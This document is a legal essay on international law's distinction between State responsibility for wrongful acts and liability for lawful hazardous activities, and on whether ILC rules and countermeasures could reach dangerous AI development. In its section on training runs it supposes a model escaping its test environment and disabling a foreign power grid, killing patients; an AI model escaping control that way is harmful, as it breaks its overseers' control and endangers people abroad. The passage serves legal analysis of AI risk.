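# Liability for lawful hazardous activities, responsibility for wrongful acts, and dangerous AI development

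## Two bodies of law and the argument about AI

International law has two separate bodies of rules about harm between States. Under the law of State responsibility, a State that breaches an obligation it owes to another must stop the breach and repair the harm. The law of international liability addresses who pays when a lawful but hazardous activity, such as running a nuclear power station, causes damage across a border. Lawyers drew the line between the two with factories, rivers, reactors and satellites in mind. Advanced artificial intelligence now raises the question of where that line falls for a new kind of activity.

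Suppose a government concludes that a rival state's AI programme is likely to produce a system that its builders cannot control, with effects far beyond the rival's borders. May that government lawfully break an obligation it owes the rival, for instance by freezing its assets or suspending a trade agreement, to make it stop? The usual legal justification is that the breach is a countermeasure, but a state may take countermeasures only in response to a wrongful act. If building dangerous AI is a lawful hazardous activity, that justification seems to be unavailable.

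Most of the relevant texts come from the International Law Commission (ILC), a body of 34 experts that the UN General Assembly set up to help develop and codify international law. Its texts do not bind States by themselves, but many of their rules reflect custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what States generally do and accept as law. In 2001 the ILC finished its articles on responsibility for internationally wrongful acts (the Articles on State Responsibility) and its draft articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities (the Prevention Articles). In 2006 it finished its principles on who bears the loss when such harm occurs (the Loss Allocation Principles).

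### What makes an act wrongful

Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a State commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 1 makes the State responsible for every such act. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the Articles in full.

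Attribution is the legal link between particular people's conduct and the State. The conduct of State organs is attributed to the State at every level, from a ministry to a local council. So is the conduct of bodies that exercise governmental authority under the State's law, and of people who act on the State's instructions or under its direction or control. A State can also make private conduct its own by acknowledging and adopting it afterwards. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) excludes other conduct in order to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the State as an organisation, and to recognise the autonomy of people acting on their own account. So when a company trains a dangerous model on its own initiative, its conduct is not attributed to the State where it has its offices.

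A State can still be responsible for its own failure to act in response to private conduct. In the ILC's example, a host State is not responsible, as such, for private individuals who seize an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way about the American embassy in Tehran, which militants seized in 1979, when it held that Iran's authorities had "failed to take appropriate steps". Thirty years earlier, in the Corfu Channel case, the Court had found Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and gave other States no warning.

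The other element is breach of an obligation, which may come from treaty or custom but must bind that State at the time of the act. Domestic law is no excuse under Article 3, so a State could not defend a breach by pointing to the licence it gave an AI laboratory. Breach does not generally require bad intent or damage. The ILC's example is a treaty in which States promise to enact a uniform law. A State that never enacts it is in breach, even if no other party can show a loss. Whether damage is required depends on the obligation. This matters a good deal for AI, because a worried State wants to act before anything has gone wrong.

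### Reparation and liability

A responsible State must end the wrongful act if it is continuing and make full reparation for the injury. If customs officers impound a refrigerated lorry from a neighbouring State in breach of a transit treaty, their State must return the lorry (restitution) and pay for the fish that rotted inside (compensation). For any injury that these cannot make good, it must acknowledge the breach or apologise (satisfaction).

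Suppose a licensed, well-run chemical works near a border has an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented, and the spill kills the fish in the next country's stretch of the river. Nobody has broken a rule, but the people downstream may still be owed money for their lost catch. Whether they are is a question of international liability, which United Nations drafters called "a different issue from that of responsibility". The ILC also uses a comparison from domestic law, where a government that lawfully takes private property for a public purpose may still owe the owner compensation.

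The two bodies of law meet at one point, when a State refuses to pay what it owes for harm caused by a lawful activity. In the ILC's scheme, the duty to pay is an obligation like any other, so the refusal is a wrongful act. The injured State could then take countermeasures, but their proper aim would be to secure payment, not to close the chemical works.

### Countermeasures and retorsion

A countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would itself be unlawful, but which Article 22 excuses because it answers another State's wrongful act. The device exists because international law has no police force. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, gives as typical cases the suspension of trade or investment rights and the freezing of assets. Since any government can claim to be the victim, and strong States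 can press the claim harder than weak ones, the ILC surrounded the right with conditions in Articles 49 to 54:

- There must be an earlier internationally wrongful act. A sincere belief in one is not enough. A State that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", in the ILC's words, and may itself incur responsibility if its view of the wrong turns out to be mistaken.
- The injured State must direct the measure at the responsible State. Obligations to third States remain in force, although third parties may suffer side effects, as when a suspended trade agreement bankrupts a company.
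- The aim must be to induce the responsible State to stop the wrong and repair it. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
- The injured State must first call on the other to comply, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer when it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights, but not the call to comply.
- The measure must be commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake.
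- The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. It ends once the responsible State has complied. It must also be suspended if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the responsible State is not implementing the procedure in good faith.
- The measure may not involve the threat or use of force. It also may not touch fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals, other peremptory norms (rules from which States cannot contract out), applicable dispute procedures or the inviolability of diplomats.

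A proportionate response need not be equivalent to the measure it answers. In the Air Service Agreement arbitration, France had refused to let American carriers switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the west coast of the United States. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Although the two measures were not equivalent, the tribunal upheld the American one because it did not appear "clearly disproportionate" to the French one.

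Two of the conditions look hard to meet in an AI case, even if there has been a wrong. One is that the State must be injured. A State counts as injured if the obligation was owed to it individually. If the obligation was owed to a group of States or to the whole international community, the breach must specially affect that State or radically change the position of all the other States to which the obligation is owed. If an AI programme endangers everybody more or less equally, it is unclear which State could claim to be injured. States that are not injured may still demand that the wrong cease, but the ILC left open whether they may take countermeasures. Dias found insufficient evidence that they can, but noted that support has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

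The other difficulty is trade, which is probably where a government would look first. Special rules that States have agreed among themselves override the general rules on countermeasures, and the World Trade Organization has such rules. A member needs prior authorisation from the organisation's Dispute Settlement Body to suspend trade concessions because another member has not complied with a ruling. A government might instead rely on the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. If the exception applies, the government's measure does not breach the agreement, so the government does not need to justify it as a countermeasure.

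A worried State could do much without needing a legal excuse. Retorsion is conduct that is unfriendly but lawful, such as cutting diplomatic relations, ending voluntary aid or imposing an embargo that breaks no treaty, and it requires no prior wrong by the other State. A State that has never promised to sell advanced chips to its rival can stop selling them for any reason. The argument about AI and countermeasures therefore matters only for steps that would breach an obligation, such as sabotaging a rival's AI project. Even then, a State might instead plead necessity, which concerns a grave and imminent peril and does not depend on a wrong by the other State.

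### The argument in four steps

The case against using countermeasures to stop dangerous AI runs as follows.

1. No rule of international law prohibits a State from building dangerous AI, or from letting companies on its territory build it.
2. In its texts on hazardous activities, the ILC treats what international law does not prohibit as lawful, and deals with the resulting harm by compensation.
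3. A State may take countermeasures only in response to an internationally wrongful act.
4. Dangerous AI development therefore lies outside the reach of countermeasures.

Step 3 is secure, since it is the plain meaning of Article 49 and the ILC calls an earlier wrongful act a "fundamental prerequisite" of any lawful countermeasure. Step 1 is easier to refute because it claims that something does not exist, so a single applicable treaty or customary rule would defeat it. It could also be true between some States and false between others. For example, if two governments signed a treaty against a certain kind of AI system, Step 1 would be false between them.

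Step 2 is well supported by the texts and their history. Under Article 1, the Prevention Articles apply to "activities not prohibited by international law" that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm, meaning harm in another State that is more than detectable. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that the ILC's first rapporteur on liability, Robert Quentin-Baxter, wanted regimes to regulate dangerous activities "without recourse to prohibition". Pemmaraju, who later held the same post, adds that a State that has taken due care is not responsible for harm that happens anyway.

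But step 2 also simplifies a good deal. The 2006 principles deal with compensation, while the 2001 articles deal with the period before any harm. In its commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2001) preferred prevention because compensation "often cannot restore the situation" that existed before an accident. Anyone who fears an uncontrollable AI system would have the same reason to prefer prevention.

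The step from 2 to 4 may also confuse whether an activity is prohibited with whether the State has handled it as its duties require. International law does not forbid chemical works like the one on the border. But if the State where it stands (the State of origin) licensed the plant without looking at the risk to the river and told the neighbouring State nothing, the State of origin may have breached its duty of prevention, even though the plant itself is permitted. That duty requires a State to take appropriate measures against significant harm to other States. The omission would be the State's own conduct, so it could not defend itself by pointing out that a private company runs the plant.

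The International Law Commission drew this distinction itself in its commentary on Article 1 of the Prevention Articles. It explained that a State's failure to fulfil the duty of prevention does not imply that the activity is prohibited, but that State responsibility "could be engaged" in such a case. It added that a State likely to be affected may demand compliance with the duty whether or not the activity is prohibited, and that making this demand does not bar the State from arguing later that the activity was prohibited.

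Step 3 requires a wrongful act, while steps 1 and 2 concern whether the activity is permitted. Step 4 therefore follows only if the State of origin has breached no duty in authorising, supervising or disclosing the AI programme. That could well be true in a given case, and it might be true in every case if the duty of prevention does not extend to AI development. The duty would also have to bind as customary law, since *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015), the International Law Commission's page on the topic, listed no treaty based on the 2001 draft.

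Timing is a further difficulty. Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a State that must prevent a given event breaches its obligation only when the event occurs. If the duty of prevention works this way, a State that fears an AI catastrophe would have no wrongful act to respond to until the catastrophe had begun. If the duty instead requires certain conduct, such as assessing the risk or warning neighbouring States, a State could breach it much earlier by failing to take those steps. The ILC declined to settle such questions in general and left them to depend on the content of each obligation.

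Even a proven breach might give the worried State less than it wants. Countermeasures are meant to bring the other State back into compliance with the duty it broke. If that duty was to assess a risk and consult its neighbours, the most natural demand is for an assessment and consultations. States likely to be affected have a right to take part in managing the risk, but the ILC's scheme gives them no veto over the activity.

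## How the International Law Commission split the subject, 1970 to 1996

Step 2 of the argument relies on the phrase "activities not prohibited by international law", which goes back to a division of labour inside the ILC. The Commission had been working on State responsibility since 1955, and by 1970 the Italian jurist Roberto Ago was its special rapporteur on the subject (the member who prepares the reports and proposes the articles). In his second report, that year, Ago set aside what he called "responsibility for risk", meaning a State's duty to answer for harm from lawful activities such as spaceflight and nuclear power. Pemmaraju recounts that Ago thought it deserved a separate study because it had an "entirely different basis" and would need different rules.

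For Ago, responsibility began with a breach, and damage had no place in the definition of a wrongful act, whereas liability for risk begins with damage and needs no breach. A definition covering both would have had to make breach and damage optional. Julio Barboza, an Argentine lawyer who took over the liability topic in 1985, drew much the same contrast in his *First Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1986). He wrote that injury, actual or potential, unified his own subject, whereas a State could commit a wrongful act without injuring anyone.

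The new subject went through several names. In 1969 the ILC wrote of risks from "certain lawful activities", and by 1973 of activities that international law does not prohibit. Between those years, some delegates in the General Assembly's legal committee suggested a third category for acts so dangerous that they fell halfway between lawful and unlawful, but the simple distinction between lawful and unlawful acts prevailed, according to the ILC's *Report of the Working Group on international liability for injurious consequences* (1978). By 1974 the topic had its lasting title, "international liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited by international law".

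### Why a duty of care seemed insufficient

States had usually understood their duty to their neighbours as one of due diligence. When the ILC took up the topic in 1978, its working group thought this would not be enough, because some modern technologies can cause an enormous accident even when the operator has kept to the strictest standards and has an excellent safety record. Victims of such an accident would have no claim based on due diligence, since nobody had failed to exercise it.

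States had dealt with the problem by treaty, one subject at a time. Some treaties made the State pay and others the operator. Their most consistent feature was absolute liability, which arises from the harm alone and was often capped at a fixed limit. The working group noted that whether States intended this limited liability to exclude a larger claim based on lack of care could depend on the subject. The group therefore accepted from the beginning that both kinds of claim could arise from the same accident.

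The first special rapporteur on the topic was Robert Quentin-Baxter, a New Zealand law professor who wanted to regulate dangerous activities without prohibiting them. *International liability for injurious consequences* (Mohamed-Ahmed, 1987), a tribute by a former Sudanese chief justice who sat on the ILC, gives Quentin-Baxter's reasons. He thought it impossible either to prohibit every useful activity that might injure another country or to let such activities proceed without regard to the people living there. He considered strict liability but doubted that governments would accept it. He built the topic on a duty of care and gave avoiding injury priority over paying for it.

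Some members of the Commission wanted the texts to state plainly that the acts in question were lawful. Quentin-Baxter told them this had never been the intention. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1735th meeting* (1982) reports his explanation that "acts not prohibited" meant acts "whether or not prohibited". He said that an activity did not become wrongful simply because it caused loss abroad, but that a State could not be acting lawfully if it used its territory in a way that caused vast losses to another State. The topic was about finding the boundary between lawful and wrongful conduct.

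### The schematic outline

At that meeting Quentin-Baxter presented a plan for the future articles, called the schematic outline. Under the outline, a government that licensed a chemical works near a border would first have to tell the neighbouring State what it knew, including the kinds and degrees of harm it foresaw and the measures it proposed. If it said nothing, the neighbour could raise the matter, and the government would then have to provide the information. It could withhold some details for reasons of national or industrial security, but it would have to say so and still indicate the danger clearly. The neighbour would not have to trust assurances it could not check.

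A neighbour that was still dissatisfied could propose a joint inquiry with experts, and the State of origin would have to cooperate in good faith to set it up. The findings would not bind either State. If the inquiry never started, took too long, or left one State unconvinced, either could call for negotiations on whether the works needed a special regime.

The negotiators would then weigh the interests on each side. Quentin-Baxter listed seventeen factors that might be relevant, including how probable and serious the harm was, whether the activity could be carried out elsewhere or by safer means, how important it was to the State of origin and how far the affected State shared in its benefits. The list was based on the principles that the State of origin should keep as much freedom of choice as was compatible with adequate protection for others and that an innocent victim should not have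 to bear the loss.

If harm occurred before the two States had agreed on anything, the State of origin owed reparation, unless reparation went against their "shared expectations". For example, neighbouring States that had put up with each other's smoke for decades might be unable to claim for it.

One clause in Quentin-Baxter's outline supports the argument that States cannot take countermeasures against dangerous activities. Under it, failure to take any of the required steps would "not in itself give rise to any right of action". He included it twice, once after the duties on information and inquiry and again after the duty to negotiate. A government could therefore hide the danger, obstruct the inquiry and refuse to negotiate, and its neighbour would have no claim on those grounds alone. Without the clause, he said, the rules of State responsibility would apply at once. Those rules include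 the right to take countermeasures. He expected a State to incur responsibility under his scheme only when it failed to make due reparation.

The clause weakened the duties he had drafted, but it fitted his aim of getting States to accommodate each other's interests instead of arguing over whether an activity was wrongful. Presumably he also thought that governments would talk more freely if a procedural lapse could not make them responsible for a wrongful act.

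The duties still had some force. If a State withheld information, the affected State could prove its case more easily, by inference and circumstantial evidence. The State of origin also had to keep the activity under review and take remedial measures, though only those it considered necessary and feasible.

The outline also had a saving clause, which preserved any right or obligation that existed independently of the articles. Quentin-Baxter explained that if the affected State believed the harm resulted from the breach of an existing rule, it could rely on that rule instead of the articles. The no-action clause thus protected a State only from claims that it had skipped a step in the outline. If some other rule of international law required the State to warn its neighbour about the chemical works, the neighbour could still complain that the State had broken that rule.

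### Barboza's changes

After Quentin-Baxter died, the ILC appointed Barboza, who made the outline his starting point. In his 1986 report he found the outline's continuing duty of review ambiguous, because so much depended on what the State of origin thought necessary. He suggested that more objective wording would make it possible to compare the precautions a State had taken with those that would have prevented the injury.

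The no-action clause had drawn criticism inside and outside the Commission because it meant that a State that neglected its duties of care faced no legal consequence. Barboza proposed deleting it from both places where it appeared. But according to Pemmaraju, he made clear that the affected State could seek redress only if the neglect caused harm. His proposal would have helped people downstream after a spill, but it would have done little for a government that discovered a reckless project across the border and wanted to act before an accident. Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility raises the same timing problem.

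Barboza had more trouble with the question of who should pay. He first proposed that the State of origin be strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, because there was no agreed system for holding operators directly responsible. Opponents answered that the activities were lawful. Taken literally, that could not be a reason for not paying, because the topic existed to address who pays when a lawful activity causes harm. The opponents may have meant, more narrowly, that a State should not have to insure other countries against harm from every private company it has properly supervised.

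In his 1994 and 1996 reports, Barboza proposed that the operator pay for transboundary harm even if it had done nothing wrong, and that the State be liable if it had failed in its duty of due diligence. The State's liability looks much like ordinary responsibility for a breach.

Developing countries had a different worry, which Sompong Sucharitkul, a Thai member of the ILC, had raised in 1982. If a company from a rich country builds a polluting factory in a poor one, he asked, is either State liable, or only the company? In 1984 gas escaped from a chemical plant at Bhopal in India and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The victims were in India, so this was not transboundary harm. But if such a plant had stood near a border, India would have been the State of origin for an activity whose risks the foreign company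 understood far better than the Indian government did.

In 1989 Barboza proposed that a State would have obligations only if it "knew or had means of knowing" that a risky activity was taking place under its jurisdiction or control. He then weakened this protection by presuming that the State had such knowledge unless evidence showed otherwise. Pemmaraju writes that the presumption did not meet the concerns of many developing countries, whose economies were growing with the help of foreign multinationals.

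By 1992 the Commission was making steady progress on prevention but could not agree on compensation. It decided to separate the two and finish prevention first, without deciding what to do about the rest. In 1994 it provisionally adopted articles requiring States to authorise hazardous activities in advance, have the risk assessed, and notify and consult the States likely to be affected.

### The draft of 1996

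Two years later a working group under Barboza put everything together in 22 articles, the fullest statement of the split before the final texts. The introduction to the International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) is probably the best evidence for the view that the ILC treated dangerous activities as lawful but the harm they caused as compensable. There the group wrote that a State might have to compensate for harm even though the acts that caused it remained lawful. If consultations failed, Article 17 allowed the State of origin to go ahead "at its own risk". The group thought this permission left the draft "neatly separated" from responsibility for wrongful acts.

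The article that gave this permission also preserved whatever rights the objecting State might have "under these articles or otherwise", so the permission was not a licence. The group called its draft residual, meaning that it covered only what other rules did not. If an existing or future rule prohibited certain conduct or consequences, State responsibility would apply and the case would fall outside the draft. Article 8 repeated the point. An activity therefore had to be "not prohibited" before the draft applied to it, and nobody could use the draft to show that a particular activity met this condition.

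Under Article 3, the State of origin's freedom to carry on or permit activities was "not unlimited" and was subject to a general obligation to prevent or minimise the risk of significant transboundary harm. The commentary added that the State had to make sure the operator took adequate precautions.

The draft was much less clear about what would follow if a State ignored this obligation. Under Article 22, that State's record on prevention was one of the factors to consider when the two States negotiated compensation, so a government that had skipped the risk assessment could expect to pay more. None of the 22 articles settled whether it would also have committed a wrongful act, which an injured State would need to establish before taking countermeasures.

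Lebanon raised a version of this problem when the Commission asked governments to comment on its next draft, which dealt only with prevention. The replies appear in the United Nations' *International liability for injurious consequences* (2000). Lebanon wrote that the draft's title suggested liability without fault, but the articles imposed duties, and a State that neglected them would be liable for any resulting damage on the basis of fault. Lebanon called this a contradiction and asked the Commission to resolve it.

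### Was the distinction necessary?

Several British international lawyers had already criticised the split, including Ian Brownlie and Michael Akehurst in the 1980s and Alan Boyle, whose 1990 article asked whether the distinction was necessary at all. They were concerned that "liability for lawful acts" confuses a lawful activity, such as running a chemical works, with an unlawful failure to control it, such as licensing the works without assessing the risk to a shared river. If that is right, one should ask what the State owed its neighbours and whether it met that obligation, rather than whether the chemical works falls under responsibility or liability.

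Members of the International Law Commission made similar points in 2000, when they debated whether to drop the phrase "activities not prohibited by international law". One argued that a prohibition might have nothing to do with the risk. A State could have promised a third country not to carry on an activity, and the member found it hard to see why that promise should affect what the State owed to the neighbour in danger. Another thought the test should be whether the activity would breach an obligation owed to the State where the harm would be felt.

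Those who wanted to keep the phrase replied that it spared victims from having to prove that their loss came from unlawful conduct. This is a serious point, because the State of origin and its operator usually hold the evidence of what went wrong, and sometimes nobody could have prevented the accident. A farmer whose land is contaminated needs compensation whether or not the accident was preventable.

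The critics could answer that States can help the farmer without a separate category, by agreeing to a strict obligation not to cause serious harm abroad. A State would breach this obligation whenever such harm occurred, however careful it had been. But every serious accident would then make the State of origin a wrongdoer and expose it to the consequences of a wrongful act, including demands to stop and possibly countermeasures. Quentin-Baxter thought that reasoning of this kind, in which a State is accountable only if its act was wrongful, would devalue the idea of wrongfulness. According to Mohamed-Ahmed, he argued that an obligation could exist even without fault.

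The defenders seem right about compensation, and the critics about prevention. A separate rule for innocent accidents is useful, but it does not justify treating a negligent or secretive State as innocent. The members who debated the phrase in 2000 were divided over whether to keep it. Pemmaraju, by then special rapporteur, told them he had found no authority for the view that a failure of due diligence made the activity itself prohibited. One view in the debate was that a State that did not comply with the future convention would still incur State responsibility, unless a special treaty provided otherwise. The ILC put both points into its commentary the following year.

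The split was therefore meant to fill a gap for victims and to encourage States to agree on safeguards before an accident. The ILC also intended to let useful but dangerous activities continue, and in 1982 its rapporteur wanted to keep some failures of cooperation from counting as wrongful acts. But neither his outline nor the 1996 draft protected an activity from a claim that it breached another rule. A government defending a dangerous AI programme would first have to show that no such rule applied, and it could not rely on the ILC's work on liability to do so.

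Some activities may even be too dangerous to come under the heading. The 1996 draft defined the relevant risk as running from a low probability of disastrous harm to a high probability of other significant harm. In its comments on the next draft, the Netherlands asked whether the Commission had left out activities with a high probability of disastrous harm because they would presumably be unlawful. The Dutch government wrote that Pemmaraju's first report did not give a clear answer, although it seemed to imply that such activities were unlawful.

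## The 2001 Prevention Articles and whether they cover AI development

In 2001 the ILC adopted nineteen articles on what a State must do to prevent dangerous activities from harming other countries. This was the part of the liability topic on which its members could agree, and they left compensation for later. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) gives the August 2001 text. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) adds the commentary as of June. If the articles cover the training of advanced AI systems, a State might commit a wrongful act by neglecting its precautions, even though nobody has prohibited AI development. Otherwise, a worried State would have to find a wrongful act under some other rule.

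### Which activities the articles cover

The articles cover an activity if it passes four tests in Article 1. International law must not prohibit the activity. It must be planned or carried out in a State's territory, or otherwise under a State's jurisdiction or control. It must involve a risk of significant transboundary harm, and that harm must result from the activity's physical consequences.

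The ILC considered adding a list of dangerous activities, but thought that new technology would soon make any list out of date. It also thought that, outside a few fields such as nuclear power and spaceflight, an activity's danger depends mainly on how and where people carry it out. So the Articles do not exclude AI merely because they do not name it.

Under Article 2, risk depends on both how likely harm is and how severe it would be. A factory that will probably pollute a neighbouring country's river qualifies, and so does a reactor that will almost certainly never melt down but would contaminate several countries if it did. A very small chance of moderate harm does not qualify, because otherwise the duties would apply to almost everything people do.

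The International Law Commission (ILC) judged risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time, so an operator who misses or underestimates a hazard is still running a risky activity. An accident that no informed observer could have foreseen does not prove that there was a risk. An activity can also become risky after it has begun. The ILC's examples were a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous and a structure in which scientists later discover a weakness.

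### Testing a training run

In a frontier training run, a developer uses a very large number of specialised chips, often for months, to produce a model more capable than its predecessors. Step 1 of the argument against countermeasures is that no rule prohibits dangerous AI development. A defending government that relies on this step concedes that its programme is "not prohibited", so the run passes the first test on the government's own case.

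The State of origin is usually easy to identify. The ILC treated territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction, so the State where the data centre is located is a State of origin. If a company has its headquarters in one country and rents computers in another, the territorial link prevails where the two States' claims to jurisdiction compete. But the definition of a State of origin also covers the State where the activity is planned, so the company's home State may have duties as well. The ILC expected States with concurrent jurisdiction to comply individually and, where appropriate, together.

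Whether a run carries the necessary risk is more controversial, because informed people disagree about how likely a model is to escape its developers' control. However, the definition includes unlikely disasters, so it covers a run, as it covers nuclear reactors, if a properly informed observer would see a small but real chance of a catastrophe abroad. The ILC gave no figure for how small the chance may be.

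The ILC extended the duty of prevention to finding out which activities carry a risk of significant transboundary harm, and described this as a continuing obligation. A government with large AI companies on its territory therefore could not avoid the duty by calling the danger speculative and declining to investigate. The risk may also change during a project. For example, a training run may look harmless at the start, but tests halfway through may show that the model can now break into other people's computers.

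The test of physical consequences is the hardest. The ILC adopted it to keep the topic manageable, and in particular to leave out harm that one State's monetary or social policies cause in another. It wanted the harm to arise from the nature of the activity, "in response to a natural law", and without an "intervening policy decision". It gave the example of a stockpile of weapons, where the risk of an accidental explosion counts but the risk that the owner will use them in a war does not.

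Suppose that a model escapes its test environment and, pursuing a goal its developers never intended, disables the control systems of a foreign electricity grid. Transformers burn out and hospital patients die. This looks like the exploding stockpile, since no person decided on the attack. The State of origin could argue that the harm came from instructions sent over a network, not from any physical quality of the data centre, such as its heat. Or it could argue that the model's own choice broke the chain of causation, as a decision to go to war would.

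The argument about the model's choice seems weak. The ILC was thinking of decisions by governments, whereas a model's unwanted behaviour is the hazard itself, much as instability is the hazard of an explosive. The argument about the network is stronger, because the reference to natural law suggests that the ILC had smoke, water and radiation in mind. Still, a computer opens a circuit breaker through ordinary physical causes. The ILC adopted the test to exclude economic and social policy, and that reason does not apply to a burnt-out transformer. An accident of this kind probably falls within the articles.

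Misuse is different because a human decision leads to the harm, as when a terrorist uses a publicly available model to help make a poison. That may not be a "policy" decision, but the State of origin could argue much more convincingly that the harm did not flow from the nature of the activity.

Suppose the model copies confidential files from a foreign ministry but leaves every machine working. Article 2 defines harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, and the ILC expected a real detrimental effect, measurable by objective standards. Losing the secrets may be very serious for the ministry, but it is hard to point to a physical consequence, so this case probably falls outside the 2001 Articles.

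Customary law may still cover non-physical harm from AI. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, argue that the customary rule behind the articles, which they call the no-harm principle, is wider than the text. They would apply it when someone uses AI to extract private data from another country or to spread disinformation there. They accept that the ILC confined its draft to physical effects, but cite practice that recognises some non-physical harm, including anxiety about possible nuclear damage, the cost of relocating a population and revenue lost when a boundary is drawn.

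These examples give the argument only limited support, because although anxiety about a nuclear accident is not a physical injury, the hazard behind it is physical. Extending the argument to stolen data would require practice in which the hazard itself consists of information.

Two treaties that Coco and Dias cite come closer. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union requires members to prevent electrical installations from disrupting telecommunications in other member States, and a 1936 convention restricts hostile broadcasting. The ILC also mentioned the 1936 convention in a footnote, as a treaty that implies a duty to assess effects abroad. But each treaty binds only its parties and covers only its own subject.

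The Articles most clearly exclude economic shocks. If a new model ruins a poorer country's main export industry by doing the same work more cheaply, no physical link connects the training run to the loss, and the harm resembles the effects that the ILC deliberately left out.

A single training run may carry all of these risks, and it falls within the articles if they cover any one of them. A government worried mostly about espionage or unemployment could still insist on precautions if the same model might also damage its power grid, but it would have to base its demand on the danger to the grid.

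### Due diligence

Article 3 requires the State of origin to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad and, where it cannot rule the harm out, to minimise the risk. The ILC used "minimise" to mean reducing the possibility of harm to its lowest point. The obligation is one of due diligence, so compliance depends on the State's conduct rather than on whether harm occurs.

The required care rises with the hazard. For what the ILC called ultra-hazardous activities, a State must design its policies to a much higher standard and enforce them with much more vigour. If the articles cover a training run because it carries a small chance of disaster, it belongs in this class. The standard also changes over time, and a State must keep up with the technology. Where the damage could be serious or irreversible, the duty may include taking precautions before there is full scientific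 certainty. But a State is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

A government could not defend itself just by showing that it had applied its own AI law correctly. The ILC drew here on the 1872 Alabama arbitration, about a warship that British shipbuilders had supplied to the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that Britain had overlooked a neutral State's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. A government whose law gave it no power to inspect or stop a dangerous run would have the same problem.

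Private ownership does not excuse the state either. In 1986 a fire at a warehouse of the chemical company Sandoz in Switzerland polluted the Rhine, which flows into Germany. Sandoz was a private company in a lawful business, but the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. The ILC cited the episode in its commentary, and it is a good counterexample to the idea that harm from a lawful activity can only be a matter of compensation.

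The ILC expected States to take the care of a "good Government", and expected more from rich States with developed institutions than from poor ones. But every State must exercise a minimum of vigilance and monitor hazardous activities on its territory. So a country that attracts foreign AI developers with cheap electricity and light regulation could ask for some allowance if its regulators were few and inexperienced, but it could not leave the developers' data centres unsupervised.

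Coco and Dias apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that because AI systems have a well-documented tendency to fail in situations they were not trained for, a State may have constructive knowledge of the resulting harm, meaning that it should have known even if it did not. They wrote in July 2021, and their examples are mostly facial recognition, autonomous weapons and the algorithms that select posts on social media. A training run is a harder case, because its dangers may come from abilities that no earlier model had. But the general point, that AI is known to be unpredictable, applies at least as strongly to training runs.

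### What a government would have to do before the run

If the articles apply and a developer tells its government that it plans to train a model well beyond any existing one, the government would have to do roughly the following.

1. Require a permit (Article 6). This covers activities already under way as well as major changes to them, such as added production capacity or the large-scale use of new technology. A developer that greatly increased its computing power would presumably need fresh permission.
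2. Base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad (Article 7). The developer may carry out the assessment, but the government must choose an authority to evaluate it and accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.
3. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, send it to the States likely to be affected, together with the technical information behind it (Article 8). The government may not decide on the permit until they have replied, for which they have up to six months.
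4. Consult those States in good faith if any of them asks (Article 9), and seek the views of the public likely to be affected, at home and abroad (Article 13).
5. Take the other States' interests into account in its decision. It may go ahead without their agreement.
6. Keep monitoring the activity and exchanging information once the run has begun (Article 12), have emergency plans ready (Article 16), and warn the other States at once if something goes wrong (Article 17). If the developer breaks the terms of its permit, the government must act and, where necessary, withdraw the permit.

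The ILC left the content of the assessment to national law, except that it must cover harm to people, property and the environment in other States. For AI, Coco and Dias propose that impartial experts examine the training data, the system's accuracy and its behaviour in unforeseen circumstances, and that developers build in ways for a human operator to override the system or shut it down. They also advise States to avoid machine learning where nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions. Nobody can fully explain the decisions of a frontier model, so this would amount to a ban on building one. The advice goes well beyond the articles, which require only that States take appropriate measures.

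The duty to notify does not fit AI well. The ILC expected an activity to concern a few States, such as the countries downstream of a factory, but an uncontrollable AI system might threaten nearly all of them. For information that could affect many States, the ILC suggested working through international organisations. Waiting up to six months would also be a heavy burden on developers racing to release their next model, and their government might not want to wait either.

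States that consult must seek a fair balance of interests in light of the factors in Article 10. These include the degree of risk, whether the harm could be prevented or repaired, the activity's importance to the State of origin, whether it would be economically viable with the cost of precautions included, and whether it could be carried out another way. For example, a developer might be able to run its tests on computers with no connection to outside networks.

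Another factor is the standard of prevention that the complaining State applies at home. The ILC thought it generally unreasonable for a State to demand much stricter precautions from a neighbour than it takes itself, although it did not treat the point as conclusive. This would matter a great deal between two rival AI powers, because a government whose own companies train equally dangerous models under looser rules would have a weak case. A country with no such companies would not face this objection.

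The ILC also thought that precautions should not cost so much that the activity is no longer viable. That is sensible for a factory whose accidents people can clean up. But nobody could repair the harm from a permanent loss of control over a system that can spread across the world, and the people of the State of origin would suffer it too. The chance of repair is one of the factors, so its absence should weigh heavily against going ahead without strong safeguards.

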